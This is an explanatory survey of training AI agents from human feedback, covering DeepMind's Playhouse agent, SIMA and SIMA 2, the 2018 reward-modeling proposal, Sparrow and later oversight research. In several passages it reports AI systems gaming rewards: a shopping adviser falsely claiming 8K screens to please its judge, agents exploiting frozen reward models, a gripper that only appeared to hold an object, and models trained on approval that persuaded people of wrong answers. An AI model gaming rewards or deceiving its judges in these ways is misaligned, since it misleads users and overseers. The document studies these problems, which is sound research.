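Raters' one protection against short-sighted marks was that they could look ahead in the recording to see how an action turned out before judging it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide evidence from chatbots that seeing outcomes first matters. They trained language models to advise simulated shoppers, with another language model playing both the shopper and the judge. When the judge gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the usefulness of the advice fell, until shoppers did worse than if they had bought nothing. One model claimed that televisions had the 8K screens the shopper wanted, when none did. When the judge first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, both usefulness and satisfaction rose.

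To address this, the team proposed collecting judgements over longer interactions. This would give the agent fewer signals to learn from, because one verdict on a five-minute episode would replace about 14 marks. The learning algorithm would then have to work out which of the agent's actions deserve credit.

Agents can also be made short-sighted on purpose. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents to maximise only the immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. An agent then has no incentive to learn a multi-step plan that exploits the reward in a way the overseer does not understand. However, it also will not learn a good plan that the overseer does not understand, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems. The overseer must also judge each action without seeing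 its actual consequences, and so cannot look ahead in a recording. Seeing the outcome helps raters who predict badly, but it also gives an agent an incentive to produce outcomes that only look good.

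## Training the interactive agent on the learned reward, 2022

The IBT model can score any moment of a Playhouse episode, but an agent also needs instructions to practise following. People could not give these live throughout training, because most reinforcement learning algorithms need too much practice and are too unstable. In the main experiments of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Interactive Agents Team used recordings of people giving instructions instead. This was simpler than training a network to imitate the human setter, which the team tried on a small scale. The team also considered collecting a vast number of recorded episodes and training on those alone, as Cabi and colleagues had done with their robot arm.

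### Practising with a recorded setter

The team calls this method setter-replay. Each practice episode works as follows:

1. The system picks a recorded episode, and the simulator rebuilds the Playhouse as it was at the start, with the same rooms and objects.
2. The recorded setter repeats everything the person did, step by step, including walking around and typing instructions.
3. The agent takes the solver's place and, unlike in the STS, acts freely from the first step.
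4. The IBT model follows the images and messages and supplies the agent's reward at each step.

The 2020 agent had also practised with replayed setters, but its reward came from the discriminator.

A recorded setter cannot react to the agent. Suppose that in the recording, a person asked for the ball to go in the box, and the solver picked the right ball without asking which one. If the agent does ask, it gets no answer. The reward model may still reward the question, but the agent gets no practice at using the answer. The recorded setter also gives the next instruction when the person originally gave it, whether or not the agent has finished the previous one. And the agent can practise only requests that people have already made.

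### What the agent optimised

The team started from an agent it had trained by imitation, which could already do many of the things that raters rewarded. The team added a network output that estimated the discounted future reward, then trained the agent on several objectives at once. Half of each training batch came from recordings of two people playing, from which the agent kept learning to copy the solver's actions and to match images with instructions. The other half came from setter-replay, where the agent learned from the reward. Each half contained 96 sequences of 50 steps, or about 13 seconds of play per sequence if the agent made 3.75 decisions a second, as MIA did.

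The reinforcement learning algorithm was V-trace, which DeepMind had introduced in 2018 for training spread over many computers. Some computers ran copies of the agent in the Playhouse, and a central one updated the network. By the time a stretch of play reached the central computer, the policy had changed, so the agent might no longer choose the same actions. V-trace corrects for this by weighting each step by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. The weight is capped, usually at 1.

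Suppose the agent picks up the right duck and earns a reward of 1.0. The network's estimate of future reward was 0.30 before this step and 0.10 after it. With the team's discount of 0.96, the step went better than expected by 1.0 + 0.96 × 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.796. If the agent had a 0.5 probability of picking up the duck then but would have a 0.2 probability now, the step gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which reduces 0.796 to 0.318. Training makes the action more likely in proportion to this number. The full algorithm also passes corrections back from later steps.

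Copying and reward had different weights for movement and for language:

| Objective | Movement | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Copying people | 1 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Relative to copying, the reward was given 25 times less weight for language than for movement. The two losses are on different scales, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it may partly explain why reinforcement learning later helped the agent less with answering questions than with moving things.

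The team also tried penalising the agent for drifting from its initial imitation policy, measured by KL divergence. Only the agent's choice of when to speak needed this penalty, and a weight of 0.001 was enough. The team does not describe what went wrong without it. An agent rewarded for every relevant message has an obvious reason to talk too much, so the penalty may have prevented a small case of reward hacking.

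The reward model apparently stayed frozen while the agent trained. In Atari, new agents had exploited frozen reward models badly in three of nine games, but those agents started from scratch. The Playhouse agent started with the kind of behaviour that raters had judged, and the copying loss kept it close to that behaviour. The team describes learned reward models as local, meaning that they give useful judgements only about behaviour close to what people have seen. It did not report training an agent on the learned reward without the copying loss, so it is unclear how much the reward model depended on that loss to avoid being exploited.

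### Results against the imitation agent

The predicted reward rose steadily during training and was about the same on held-out episodes, so the agent had not just memorised particular rooms and requests. But the predicted reward would also rise if the agent were exploiting errors in the reward model, so the team needed measures on which the agent had not trained.

One of the six scripted tasks, Position, was to put one object next to another. The imitation agent stopped improving on this task after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning at that point roughly doubled the success rate, while continuing with imitation alone brought no improvement, so longer training does not explain the gain. The agent trained with both behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning (BC+RL) also did better than the imitation agent on the other five scripted tasks.

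The team then tested the agents on a new version of the STS, with 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people were told to challenge the agent. The first version had used recordings of two people playing together. Some requests were vague, and others depended on knowing what an object is for, such as placing "the object which is used to dry" next to something to sit on. One asked the agent to eat two fruits, which may not be possible in the Playhouse. Raters scored the BC+RL agent significantly higher than the imitation agent, and it finished tasks sooner.

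In live play, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and judged whether it had carried out each one. The BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time. The team describes this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, so human solvers apparently succeeded about 96% of the time. In the 2021 tests, MIA had succeeded just over 70% of the time, though with different setters and requests.

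The gain in speed was largest for instructions that required movement. The team does not explain the gain, but the discounting of future rewards is one plausible cause, because it favours rewards that arrive sooner. An agent trained by imitation has no such incentive to act quickly, and it also copies people's hesitation.

Reinforcement learning on the learned reward improved the imitation agent more than enlarging it did. The BC+RL agent, with 71 million weights, beat an imitation agent with 165 million on the scripted tasks and the STS. It was not necessarily less expensive to produce, because the reward model had needed more than five million marks from raters.

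### An agent trained on hand-written rewards

The team also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks, using the tasks' scoring programs as the reward. The agent did well on those tasks, but raters scored it poorly on the STS. The team suggests that it could not generalise from the scripted instructions to the variety of things people ask for.

The comparison changes both the reward and the tasks. The agent with scripted rewards practised six kinds of artificial request, while the BC+RL agent practised thousands of requests that people had typed. The experiment therefore does not test whether a learned reward is more accurate than a hand-written one for the same task. But the two differences are hard to separate, because a program can only score tasks that somebody has written a rule for. For the team's example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you", a reward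 function has to accept many wordings and many places to put the cup, and ignore the cup's colour. The advantage of the learned reward is that it can score such requests, even if it makes mistakes on them.

### Larger networks and an imitated setter

The team trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million weights, scaling the imitation agent, reward model and final agent together. The BC+RL agent beat the imitation agent at every size, and its results improved with each increase. The improvement over imitation was larger for moving objects than for answering questions. Because the reward model grew along with the agent, it is unclear from this test which of the two needed the extra capacity. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models for language are harder to over-optimise, so at least some of the improvement may have come from better rewards.

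To get a setter that can react, the team trained an agent to imitate people giving instructions, froze it, and had the solver practise with it. The setter's requests have to make sense, be possible in the room, and vary enough to be worth practising. The early setter in the 2020 experiment often asked for impossible things.

Solvers trained with the imitated setter did as well in live play as those trained with setter-replay, but significantly worse on the 162 scenarios. The team suspected that the difficulty of these scenarios explained the gap, so it tested both solvers on the easier scenarios of the first STS, where they scored about the same. An imitated setter probably makes mostly ordinary requests, and a solver trained only on those is unprepared for harder ones.

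Live play did not distinguish between two agents that differed clearly on hard requests, so people probably asked mostly for things that both agents could do. A user with more demanding requests would see a success rate lower than 89%.

### Two rounds of building a tower

People had so far judged the imitation agent, and the team had trained a better agent on those judgements. Because the better agent made different mistakes, which nobody had marked yet, the team tested whether it could repeat the cycle of judging and training on a single task, building a tower.

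In the first round, setters followed a prompt to ask the imitation agent to build a tower, varying the objects and the location. This produced 55,000 episodes. The team trained a reward model on raters' marks of these episodes, then used it to train a new agent. In the second round, setters made the same kind of request to the new agent, producing another 66,000 episodes. The team trained the reward model on both sets and used it to train another agent. Raters then compared the agents on a Standardised Test Suite (STS) made for this task. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people.

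The people in this comparison were ordinary players, who had done much worse than experts on the first STS. The team says its agents exceeded average human performance on "narrow diagnostics", which fairly describes the tower result.

In both rounds, the team started the reward model and the agent from the weights of the original imitation agent, so the gain in the second round came from the additional feedback, not from continued training of the first agent. The second reward model had about twice as much data as the first, including feedback on a better agent. The team did not collect all 121,000 episodes from the imitation agent for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fresh feedback from the benefit of more feedback. The Atari experiments and the later work on language models both suggest that fresh feedback matters. The team left open how much data each round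 needs and how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

If these episodes lasted five minutes, like the others, the setters also spent about 10,000 hours on this one task, not counting the raters' time. The result shows that repeated feedback can work in the Playhouse, but collecting it for every task a household robot might meet would take too much human time.

The team also did not show that the cycle works for language. It mentions preliminary experiments on a question-answering task, naming objects, but the sentence breaks off before giving the result. The team connects these experiments with the smaller gains in question answering elsewhere, and thought that methods used to train chatbots might help. The gains were probably smaller partly because a question gives raters less to mark. Raters can mark each step of building a tower, but the answer to "what colour is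 the chest?" is a single message.

### SIMA, 2024

DeepMind's next agents for simulated worlds did not use the 2022 method. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), a single agent that follows instructions in several research environments and commercial video games. One of the research environments is the Playhouse, with better graphics and new activities such as cooking. SIMA sees only the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse, so it can play any of the games.

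SIMA learned by behavioural cloning, with an additional task of predicting whether it had reached its goal, and used no reinforcement learning or reward model. Abi Raad and colleagues do not discuss why they left out the 2022 method, but they describe obstacles that would have made it difficult. Each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, so they could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning often uses. Setter-replay also depends on returning a game to exactly the same state, which is hard to do with commercial games.

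Without a reward, the researchers needed another way to make the agent's actions depend on the instruction. They had the policy score each possible action with and without the instruction, then added the difference, multiplied by an adjustment strength, to the score with the instruction. If an action scores 2.0 with the instruction and 1.0 without it, and the strength is 1, its final score is 2.0 + 1 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 3.0. An action that scores the same either way gains nothing. On a subset of the research environments, this made the agent follow instructions noticeably better. The method serves the same purpose as the swapped instructions in the 2022 reward model but requires no training on feedback.

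In commercial games, some tasks produce an on-screen message that a program can detect. People still judged the other tasks by watching videos of the agent. These raters had at least 16 hours of experience in the game, and usually five of them rated each video. They were told to fail the agent if it did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

By this strict standard, SIMA succeeded in 34% of a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent that was not given the instructions. These results cannot be compared with the 89% from the Playhouse, because most of SIMA's training instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out. SIMA's main advance was its breadth. It performed 67% better on average than agents trained on a single environment, which means that recordings from one game help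 an agent play another.

### SIMA 2 and a language model as judge

The next version uses reinforcement learning again, but with less direct human feedback. For *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Gemini, Google's family of language models that can also process images, to copy recorded play. Most of the recordings came from people, some of whom played the setter and solver roles from the Playroom. The agent then practised on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checks for success.

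This approach resembles that of the 2022 agent trained on scripted rewards, which had done badly with real requests, but the number of tasks and the starting point differ. Contractors explored the games from random positions and suggested tasks. The team also ran its checking programs over all the human recordings to find moments when someone had completed a goal, and turned these into further tasks. The underlying language model already understood far more wordings than the 2022 agent did, including instructions in French or in emojis.

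SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. Some time limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. Bolton and colleagues report how the reinforcement learning stage changed the model's scores on coding, maths and science tests, but not how much it improved play, so it is unclear whether the checking programs or the human recordings produced most of the gain.

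The checking programs work only in the games they were written for. To let SIMA 2 learn in new worlds, the team used two more copies of Gemini. One looks at the current situation and sets a task. The other watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 on criteria that include whether the agent finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

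People influence this judge only indirectly. Raters compared pairs of attempts at the same task, and the team adjusted the wording of the criteria until Gemini's scores matched the raters' preferences on a small set of pairs. Side-by-side comparison works here because both attempts start from the same saved game with the same instruction. The 2022 team had given it up because Playhouse episodes were too different to compare. Bolton and colleagues do not report how often the judge agrees with people.

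| | Playhouse agent, 2022 | SIMA, 2024 | SIMA 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from recordings of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on human marks | None | Checking programs |
| Reward in new worlds | Not tested | None | Scores from Gemini |
| Role of human judgements | Train the reward model and evaluate the agent | Evaluate the agent | Evaluate the agent and adjust Gemini's criteria |

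The team tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same judge provided both these scores and the training reward, and people did not rate the attempts, so the rise could also have come from the agent learning to exploit the judge.

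A second experiment in ASKA provides a more independent check. The team let Gemini choose the tasks as well, then manually instructed the resulting agent as it played through the game's early stages. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. The game's rules determine whether a player has reached a stage, so lenient judging cannot explain this result, although it is only a single demonstration.

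The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates a scene as the user moves through it. After training in generated city scenes, the agent scored higher on nearly all of the tasks in those scenes, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained. Gemini again judged the agent's performance, but generated worlds have no internal game record against which to check its judgments.

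### Developments in 2026

Google was still showing SIMA 2 at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, and does not appear to have released a third version by late October. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, present a new generator of interactive worlds that Gemini models help to steer. While Genie 4 generates the scene, one of these models breaks goals into steps and checks that actions have succeeded, according to *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*. DeepMind has said that such worlds could be used to train agents like SIMA, but a scene stays consistent for at most two minutes (Free Press Journal, *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*), less than half the length of a Playhouse episode.

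Some agents now are not trained on play at all. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose model the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and died 605 times, but they killed the dragon after a little over 27 hours. SIMA 2, which had not trained on Minecraft either, had completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories of much shorter challenges. The two results measure different abilities, because SIMA 2 played from the screen with keyboard and mouse, while the Gemini 4 agents used a software library for controlling Minecraft characters.

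The Minecraft agents needed no reward model during the run, and their success was easy to verify by checking whether the dragon was dead. Most requests in the Playhouse had no such test, so the 2022 team had asked people to judge whether the agent succeeded.

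## What the experiments showed about the 2018 alignment proposal

When Leike and colleagues published their proposal in 2018, they cited the existing Atari results and grid-world work on instructions as prototypes. Only the robot work of 2019 and the Playhouse work came afterwards, and the Playhouse team did not set out to test the proposal. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the two Atari papers and the robot paper, but not the proposal, even though Leike and colleagues had thanked Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap, who later led the Playhouse work, for detailed feedback. The Playhouse team wanted agents that interact naturally with people, so its results are evidence about the idea behind the proposal but do not address several of the proposal's main questions.

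### The proposal and its two assumptions

The 2018 proposal uses the same basic scheme as the Atari experiments, in which a network learns a reward function from a user's feedback while an agent trains on the learned reward. Leike and colleagues hoped this could scale to agents far better than people at many tasks, and they based this hope on two assumptions.

1. A network can learn what users want accurately enough. Most people manage to understand what others want, and neural networks already learn fuzzy distinctions, such as cats from dogs, when they have enough labelled examples.
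2. For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" may mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of observations and actions) in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, a function that rewards the agent every few steps only while its history belongs to H will make the best policy an aligned one. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that a network can learn this function from a practical amount of feedback. The proof also requires a reward that depends on the whole history. The Atari reward models received only four successive screens as input, so they couldn't represent most functions of this kind, whereas the 2022 reward model received the whole episode so far.

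The more ambitious part of the proposal, recursive reward modeling, is meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided, such as writing machine code or making changes to an ecosystem whose effects appear late. People first train an agent A₁ on a simpler task they can judge. A₁ then helps them judge a more capable agent A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person would have to read a whole novel for every judgement. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge the result.

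Leike and colleagues compare this to logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behaviour x that passes a person's check φ, which corresponds to the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes". With one helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, such as a criticism of x, and the person judges x taking y into account. Each further helper adds another "for all" or "there is". Nearly every statement that mathematicians care about has this form, so the scheme could in principle apply to a very wide range of tasks.

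The analogy assumes that every check is correct. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. They warn that if people forget to check some aspect of the result, the agent may push that aspect in any direction. They present the scheme as a set of research questions, with no guarantee of success, and leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow.

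### Learning what people want

The 2017 experiments with simulated robots support the first assumption, since agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. But the test was easy, because the true reward was a simple formula of distances, positions and velocities, and the reward model did not have to learn a fuzzy concept.

In Enduro, the reward model trained on contractors' labels followed the game score closely, especially over long stretches of play. In Q\*bert, Ibarz and colleagues found that the model did not learn from the contractors' labels to distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two. Over 1,000 steps, the learned reward still followed the score. The 2018 proposal needs reward models only to be accurate enough, which presumably allows for errors like this one.

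Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest failure. The contractors marked down deaths, which don't lower the score, and their agent became passive. Nobody wanted a player who does nothing, so the method did not learn what people wanted, although the network did learn what the contractors' badly chosen labels expressed. This still counts against the proposal, which needs people to turn a wish into labels as well as a network that generalises from them. Leike and colleagues knew that people tend to reward steps towards a goal instead of the goal, and suggested that algorithms should learn how each person gives feedback. In later experiments, DeepMind instead changed what it asked people for, from comparisons to sketched curves and then to marks.

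In the proposal, Leike and colleagues also claim that a separate reward model makes an agent easier to trust, because researchers can check the model on its own. As an example, they reprint the Atari plots of learned reward against game score and list Hero among the games where the two agree well. But Hero was also one of the three games in which a new agent exploited the frozen reward model, so close agreement in a plot doesn't justify trusting a reward model with a different agent. Keeping the reward model separate did help Ibarz and colleagues work out whether a bad score came from the reward, the labels or the learning algorithm.

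The Playhouse was a harder test because no formula defines "near" or "a row of yellow fruits". The agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time in live play, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone. This result is the best evidence in the series that a network can learn such concepts well enough to improve an agent.

The Playhouse experiments also differed from the proposal in who taught the agent. Leike and colleagues envisioned one user teaching one agent, but most Playhouse raters judged whether an agent had done what somebody else asked. This works because people largely agree on what "put the duck on the shelf" means. The experiments showed that contractors can teach an agent to follow ordinary requests, but they provided little evidence about teaching it the wishes of someone with unusual tastes.

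### Whether judging is easier than doing

The backflip experiment fits the second assumption best. The people who chose between clips could not have steered a one-legged robot through a flip, yet they taught it to do one in under an hour. In Pong, an agent trained on comparisons and demonstrations far outscored the person who recorded the demonstrations, but the synthetic oracle supplied the comparisons, and contractors' labels gave clearly worse results. The tower experiment is stronger evidence than Pong because people made the judgements, and after two rounds the agent did better than the ordinary players it was compared with.

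All three tasks have results that are easy to see, such as whether a robot lands on its foot or a tower stands. When the result was harder to see, raters approved the wrong thing, as with the simulated gripper that only appeared to hold an object. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short Q\*bert clips of 2017 were confusing to judge.

Judging also did not save time. The Atari demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game, while the full schedule of comparisons took about nine hours, roughly 6 to 45 times as long. In the Playhouse, pairs of players spent about 26,000 hours making the recordings behind the 2021 agent, or 52,000 hours of human work. Raters marked about 30,000 hours of footage for the 2022 reward model, and people had to play most of those episodes first. Judging did require less skill than doing, and it produced agents that imitation could not.

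The Playhouse results seem to confirm an exception that Leike and colleagues named to their second assumption. If a task has only a few possible outcomes, such as answering a yes-or-no question, checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. To judge whether "blue" is the right colour for a chest, a rater has to find the chest and look, which is all the agent had to do. The Playhouse agent gained less from human judgements on questions than on moving objects. The team did not explain why. The exception may be only part of the reason, because the team also gave the learned reward much less weight for language. Leike and colleagues suggested asking the agent to explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. DeepMind's chatbot researchers tried something similar in the same year as the Playhouse experiments.

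### What the judgements cost

One of the proposal's three requirements was that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than agents trained in other ways. The Atari experiments made this look achievable. People judged less than 1% of the agent's steps, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling for one game cost about $36, roughly as much as the computing.

The Playhouse used 364,690 five-minute episodes. Watching each one once would cost about $220,000 at the wage behind the $36 figure, roughly $7.25 an hour. Leike and colleagues had a rougher rule for annotating films, ten hours of work per hour of footage at $10 an hour, which would put the cost at about $3 million. Raters could skip through the videos, so the true cost may be closer to $220,000, but neither estimate includes paying the people who played the episodes.

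The share of practice that people judged had probably risen as well. Each training update used 96 sequences of about 13 seconds, or 21 minutes of play, so 85,000 updates would use as much play as the marked footage contains. That footage would be less than 1% of the agent's practice only if training ran for more than 8.5 million updates, and the imitation agent had stopped improving on one test after about 700,000.

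The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Playhouse, because an Atari reward model covers one game and the Playhouse model covered thousands of requests. No method that used less human feedback did as well. The agent trained on hand-written rewards failed on real requests, and an imitation agent more than twice as large did worse than the agent trained with the reward model. DeepMind later stopped relying on this kind of feedback. Its 2024 agent, SIMA, had no reward model, and SIMA 2 learned from programs that checked its results and from scores given by Gemini.

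### Two answers to exploitation

Leike and colleagues called reward gaming, in which an agent exploits errors in the reward function, "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Their first remedy was online feedback, and the evidence for it comes from Atari. Reward models worked while people or an oracle kept correcting them, but the same models failed in three of nine games once they were frozen.

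The Playhouse team used a different remedy. It apparently kept the reward model fixed while an agent trained, and relied on the copying loss to keep the agent close to human behaviour. The team collected new judgements only in the tower experiment, between rounds. This suited the Playhouse, where a person has to spend five minutes with the agent to give new feedback, whereas an Atari rater can compare two clips in a few seconds.

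The copying loss works against the proposal's goal of building agents that could find solutions no person would think of. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended. They listed imitation as an alternative to reward modeling that was unlikely to stay competitive, though it might serve as a stepping stone. In 2022 it was a permanent part of the training. An agent that stays near human behaviour can be faster and steadier than people, as the tower agent was, but it is less likely to discover anything like AlphaGo's move. Wolf and colleagues later faced a similar trade-off when they restarted each round of training from the original language model.

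The evidence for the two remedies is also unequal. Ibarz and colleagues directly compared reward models trained online with frozen ones, while the Playhouse team reported no such test of its copying loss.

The proposal lists nine further remedies for the problems it expected, and the experiments covered them unevenly.

| Remedy | Use in the experiments, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|
| Feedback on behaviour that has not happened yet | Partly, through swapped instructions and answers in the Playhouse |
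| Existing films, books and recordings | Partly, through stored robot recordings |
| Feedback on details and on the overall result, kept separate | None |
| Goals stated in ordinary language | The Playhouse; the grid world used a formal language |
| Planning ahead with a model of the environment | None |
| Hard limits on what the agent may do | None |
| Deliberate searches for weaknesses in the reward model | None |
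| Estimates of the reward model's uncertainty | To choose questions in 2017, with mixed results; Xu and Denil withheld reward in unfamiliar states |
| Networks whose design helps them generalise as intended (inductive bias) | Partly, through the grid world's network with a module for each word |

Planning and hard limits were meant to stop an agent from doing serious harm before anyone could give feedback on it. Leike and colleagues mention a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients and an assistant that sends an email it should not have written. In a simulator, such a mistake does no real harm, so researchers had no need to prevent it. Preventing it would also require a reward model that is accurate in situations the agent has never visited. The Playhouse team wrote that its reward models were useful only near the current policy, and that the same was true of most work of this kind.

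### What no experiment tested

No agent helped a person judge another agent in any of these experiments. The closest was the 2020 network that predicted raters' verdicts, but it was meant to replace the raters, not to show them what they had missed. In the co-pilot recordings, the helper was a second person. The experiments therefore did not test the step that was supposed to extend reward modeling beyond human ability, or whether errors accumulate.

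The researchers chose tasks that people could judge. Christiano and colleagues even removed the part of the robots' true reward that a viewer could not see. This was sensible for an experiment on learning from people, but it left out the hidden qualities that a person would need an assistant to judge.

Finally, no agent was capable enough to work out what its judges believed and take advantage of it. White lines in the scene exposed the simulated gripper's trick, but a more capable agent might find one that such lines don't reveal. Leike and colleagues raised this problem about debate, an alternative in which two copies of an agent argue and a person picks the winner. They asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were much better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to reward modeling, since its agents also train to win people's approval.

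The agents of the time were arguably not capable enough to test whether agents could help people evaluate complex work. An agent that struggled to count objects in a room could hardly have helped anyone review a research paper. The experiments tested the proposal's basic method, learning rewards from human judgments, and it worked well enough to build on, but only where the raters could see what they were judging.

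### Sparrow and the move to language models

Language models' outputs are well suited to side-by-side comparison, a method the Playhouse team had given up. The models also came closer to the proposal's idea of an agent that could help with judging, because they can write summaries, explanations and criticisms.

In September 2022 DeepMind (2022) announced Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web with Google and that learned from the judgements of research participants. The researchers changed the raters' task in two ways. They divided the requirements for good conversation into rules, had raters judge each one separately, and trained reward models that took the rule into account. They also had Sparrow show evidence from its sources for factual claims so that raters could check them.

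Sparrow's separate rules and its use of evidence both resemble parts of the 2018 proposal. The rules divide a hard judgement into easier ones, as the helpers for the fantasy novel would, except that people wrote the rules themselves. As Leike and colleagues warned, training may distort whatever the rules leave out. The evidence serves the same purpose as the explanation they had suggested for short answers. For factual questions, it supported Sparrow's answer 78% of the time, so a rater who checked only whether an answer had a source would have been wrong in about one case in five. When people tried to make Sparrow break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time.

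DeepMind did not release Sparrow. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2018 Atari experiment at OpenAI and co-written the debate proposal, told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that the system had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". The Playhouse team cited the Sparrow paper and thought methods from such chatbots might improve its own agent's answers. By then ideas were moving from language models to simulated worlds, whereas in 2017 they had moved the other way.

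The label savings that Asghari and colleagues reported in 2026 show that some of the concerns about cost in the proposal have eased. Exploitation remains a problem that Wolf and colleagues in 2025 and Guerreiro in 2026 had to deal with.

### Helping people judge

Researchers have also begun to test the recursive part of the proposal. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, trained a language model to write criticisms of summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries written to mislead them. This is the first step of the recursion, in which a model helps but a person still makes the final judgement. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not include in their criticisms, so the absence of criticism is poor evidence that a summary has no flaws.

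Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the second assumption in 2024. They trained language models on human approval in two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing programs, and gave the judges limited time. The models became better at convincing people but not at getting the answers right, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before the training. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone. For tasks like these, judging a result is easier than producing it only if the judge has enough time or help.

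Whether other agents can supply that help seems to depend on what the judge lacks. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with weaker language models as judges in place of people. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They were also clearly more accurate than judges working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

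Another way to assist the judge is to show what happens next, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping advisers. Their judges were again language models, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

SIMA 2 went furthest in replacing human judges with a model. In new worlds, people influenced Gemini's scores only through the wording of its criteria. Leike and colleagues had expected people to do a smaller share of the work as the chain of agents grew, leaving details to automated systems once they trusted them to be competent. The SIMA 2 researchers published no rate of agreement between Gemini and people that could support such trust.
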